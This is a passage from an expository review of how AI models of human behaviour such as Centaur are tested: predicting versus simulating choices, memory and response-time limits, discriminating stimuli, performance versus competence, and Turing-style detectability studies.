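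This is a good reply to the claim that the choices alone are generally enough. But the test doesn't cleanly measure how much each kind of information contributes. A negative R means the models did worse than guessing would have, so the unfamiliar wording probably distorted their predictions. Training new models on the masked prompts could separate this effect from the loss of information. Oh and Gobet also tested smaller models related to Centaur, which may not use information the way Centaur does.

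The small models were surprisingly good at predicting new participants' responses in familiar experiments. After training, a model with 0.6 billion parameters scored 0.528 (lower is better), close to the 0.524 that Oh and Gobet measured for their reproduction of the 70-billion-parameter Centaur. The small model matched or beat the reproduction when more adjustable parameters were added during training. The largest model they trained, with 14 billion parameters, scored only slightly better, at 0.509.

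Model size mattered more on 18 Psych-201 experiments that were not in the training data. The eight models in the main comparison scored between 0.788 and 1.033, and larger models generally did better. Only three of the 14 trained models beat a 14-billion-parameter model not trained on Psych-101. Success with new people in familiar experiments therefore does not reliably predict success in new experiments.

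Oh and Gobet suggest using their models to estimate how predictable people's choices are, so that psychologists can see where a theory misses a pattern. For that purpose, a model only needs to predict well, whether or not it thinks like a person. Oh and Gobet don't present their models as theories of cognition.

### Predicting the next choice and playing the game

Most of Centaur's scores come from predicting one choice at a time, with the participant's real earlier choices in the prompt. In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) tested whether Centaur could also produce a whole series of choices by itself.

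A model can predict a person's choices accurately without behaving like that person. For example, a participant might choose one slot machine 55 times, notice that it has stopped paying, and switch to a second machine for the remaining 45 trials. A rule that always predicts a repeat of the last choice would be right on 98 of the final 99 trials. But if the same rule were used to play the game, it would never switch machines.

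In one test, the better of two machines paid out 80 percent of the time for 50 trials, then swapped odds with the other. Centaur predicted the next choice better than Llama, but it adapted less well than Llama when it played by itself. In some runs it never switched to the machine that had become better. Namazova and colleagues used choices generated by a formula for learning from rewards as the standard here, so this test alone doesn't show how far Centaur's behavior was from people's.

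The other two tests used human data. In the horizon task, people choose between two slot machines either once or six times. With six choices, they explore more at first because they have time to use what they learn. Centaur didn't reproduce this pattern. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which was not in its training data, people must discover a sorting rule and notice when it changes. Centaur stuck to an old rule or abandoned one that still applied more often than people did.

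These results are hard to reconcile with those of Binz and colleagues, who also had Centaur play the horizon task. They report that Centaur earned an average of 54.1 points, compared with 52.8 for people, and explored to a similar degree. Some of the disagreement may come from the two teams analysing different statistics, since a model can earn as much as people do overall without exploring at the same moments.

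Binz and colleagues also simulated a two-step task, in which a first choice affects which options come next. Some people plan ahead, some repeat choices that were recently rewarded, and others mix the two. Centaur's simulated participants showed a similar mixture, which is better evidence of a match to a population than an average score. However, Da Pelo and colleagues found that other language models could predict people's choices on this task about as well as Centaur without being trained on it, if they were given information about its structure.

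A simulator can still be useful if it works differently from a person. Namazova and colleagues compare the ideal simulator to AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes without modelling how proteins fold. *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) used Centaur to simulate 25 participants in each of a series of experiments, then checked the resulting theories against ten human experiments. That final check is essential because, as Centaur's developers told BBC Science Focus in *This 'digital brain' could soon simulate ethically forbidden experiments*, the model can do well in new experiments but "there are no guarantees".

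### Tests that can separate similar models

If two models fit existing data equally well, more data of the same kind may not show which is more like people. Researchers need to test the models in a situation where they should behave differently.

One approach is to change a single factor, such as the length of a list of digits in a short-term memory test, and keep everything else the same. ArnoldIT's *The human mind in software it is alive* (2025) quotes a news report on tests by the cognitive scientist Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues, in which Centaur recalled up to 256 digits. People usually recall about seven. Psych-101 includes a digit-span task, so Centaur was trained on people's answers for ordinary lists, but it evidently did not acquire the limit that makes people fail on long ones.

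Bowers also reports that Centaur could give response times of 1 millisecond if prompted to. This result is less revealing, because the response time is just a number Centaur generates, not a measurement of how long a human takes to respond. But both results support the criticism in *Centaur: A model without a theory* that Centaur lacks basic human constraints and has not faced severe tests.

Oh and Gobet shuffled the order of trials in two experiments. In one, people picked the odd one out of three objects. The trials were independent, and shuffling the earlier ones barely changed the trained models' predictions. In the other, people chose between smaller rewards soon and larger rewards later. Each offer depended on the previous answer, so shuffling should have changed the predictions, and it did. The models had learned something about when order matters, but this doesn't show that they represent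 the tasks as people do.

Researchers can also check whether a known human effect appears in a model. People who write an essay against their own opinion often move towards the view they defended, especially if they believe they chose to write it. Psychologists often attribute this to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting thoughts. Lehr and colleagues reported a similar effect in ChatGPT-4o. Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025) reply in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant* that the effect can be explained without cognition or dissonance, because anything in a model's prompt can affect the text that follows.

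Their reply is fair, but it would apply to any effect in a language model, so it doesn't explain why this one appeared. The case shows that finding a human effect in a model is, by itself, weak evidence of human-like thinking, particularly if the model's training text describes the effect. Not finding the effect in a fair test can be more informative, as with the horizon task.

A third method is to search for items on which models disagree. If two models make the same prediction on 95 of 100 items, people's answers to those 95 can't show which model is better, so it makes sense to collect answers to the other five. Golan and colleagues did this in their 2022 study of sentence pairs, and also created new disagreements by changing words. A program started with "Luke has a ton of experience with winning" and replaced words to make the sentence less probable according to GPT-2 but no less probable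 according to another model, ELECTRA. The result was "Nothing has a world of excitement and joys".

These artificial pairs separated the models even more clearly than natural ones, and the three weakest models agreed with people less often than chance. All nine models, even GPT-2, also rated some altered sentences at least as probable as the originals, which people usually preferred. Because the program searched for sentences that would be hard for the models, the results don't show how often the models would disagree with people about ordinary text.

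Psychologists could test Centaur in the same way. They could look for experiments in which Centaur and a cognitive model make opposite predictions, then run those experiments with people.

### What a system can do and what it does

Even a well-chosen test measures only performance, which is what a system does under particular conditions. Competence is what the system knows or is able to do. A fluent speaker who makes a grammatical slip when tired still knows the grammar. In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020), the psychologist Chaz Firestone argues that people and machines may perform differently because of the test conditions, and recommends giving both similar constraints before concluding that they differ in competence.

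*Not Even Wrong* (Orr, Cranford and colleagues, 2025) points out that many participants saw images or had to respond at a set pace, while Centaur received a written version of the experiment that the developers had not given to people. In a go/no-go task, for example, people press a key for some signals and hold back for others, and they often make mistakes because they press too quickly. Someone reading a description of each signal at leisure would probably make far fewer. Centaur may predict the original mistakes correctly, but it can't be making them by pressing a key too quickly.

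More fundamentally, a theory of memory should rule some things out, such as memories that get stronger the longer they go unused. Orr and colleagues also argue that Centaur could learn even this pattern if it appeared regularly in the data. Its predictive success alone therefore doesn't show why human memory works one way and not the other. Researchers might find out why by examining Centaur's internal processing.

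The distinction between performance and competence also limits what one can infer from accuracy. A low score may come from the test's format rather than a lack of ability, as with the Socrates models' zero on the economics contest. A model can also score well without the ability being tested, as when it finds the right option without reading the question. Human accuracy needs the same caution, since people in the silhouette study saw each image only briefly.

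### Can a judge tell the difference?

Turing-style tests compare human and machine answers by having a judge try to tell them apart, rather than by measuring a distance between them. Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues (2025), in *Can Machines Imitate Humans?*, ran 72,191 such tests with 1,916 human judges on six language and vision tasks. They measured how detectable the machines were by averaging the share of human answers that judges recognized as human and the share of machine answers they recognized as machine-made. A score of 50 percent means judges couldn't tell the two apart.

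In conversations, judges recognized 66 percent of the human contributions and 47 percent of the machine ones, for an average of 56.5 percent. Many of the models were old, including GPT-3 and ChatGPT-3.5, so these figures don't describe current systems. Simple machine-learning programs were much better judges than people, which shows that the answers still differed in ways people missed. The models' ability to pass as human correlated little with standard measures of their performance.

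A judge who sees one answer at a time can easily miss a difference between distributions. Suppose people split 70/30 between answers A and B, and a model always gives A. A person might well have given any of the model's answers. If half the answers come from people and half from the model, even a judge who knows both distributions can identify the source only 65 percent of the time. With ten independent answers, all from people or all from the model, the judge could be right about 99 percent of the time, because ten people would rarely all choose A.
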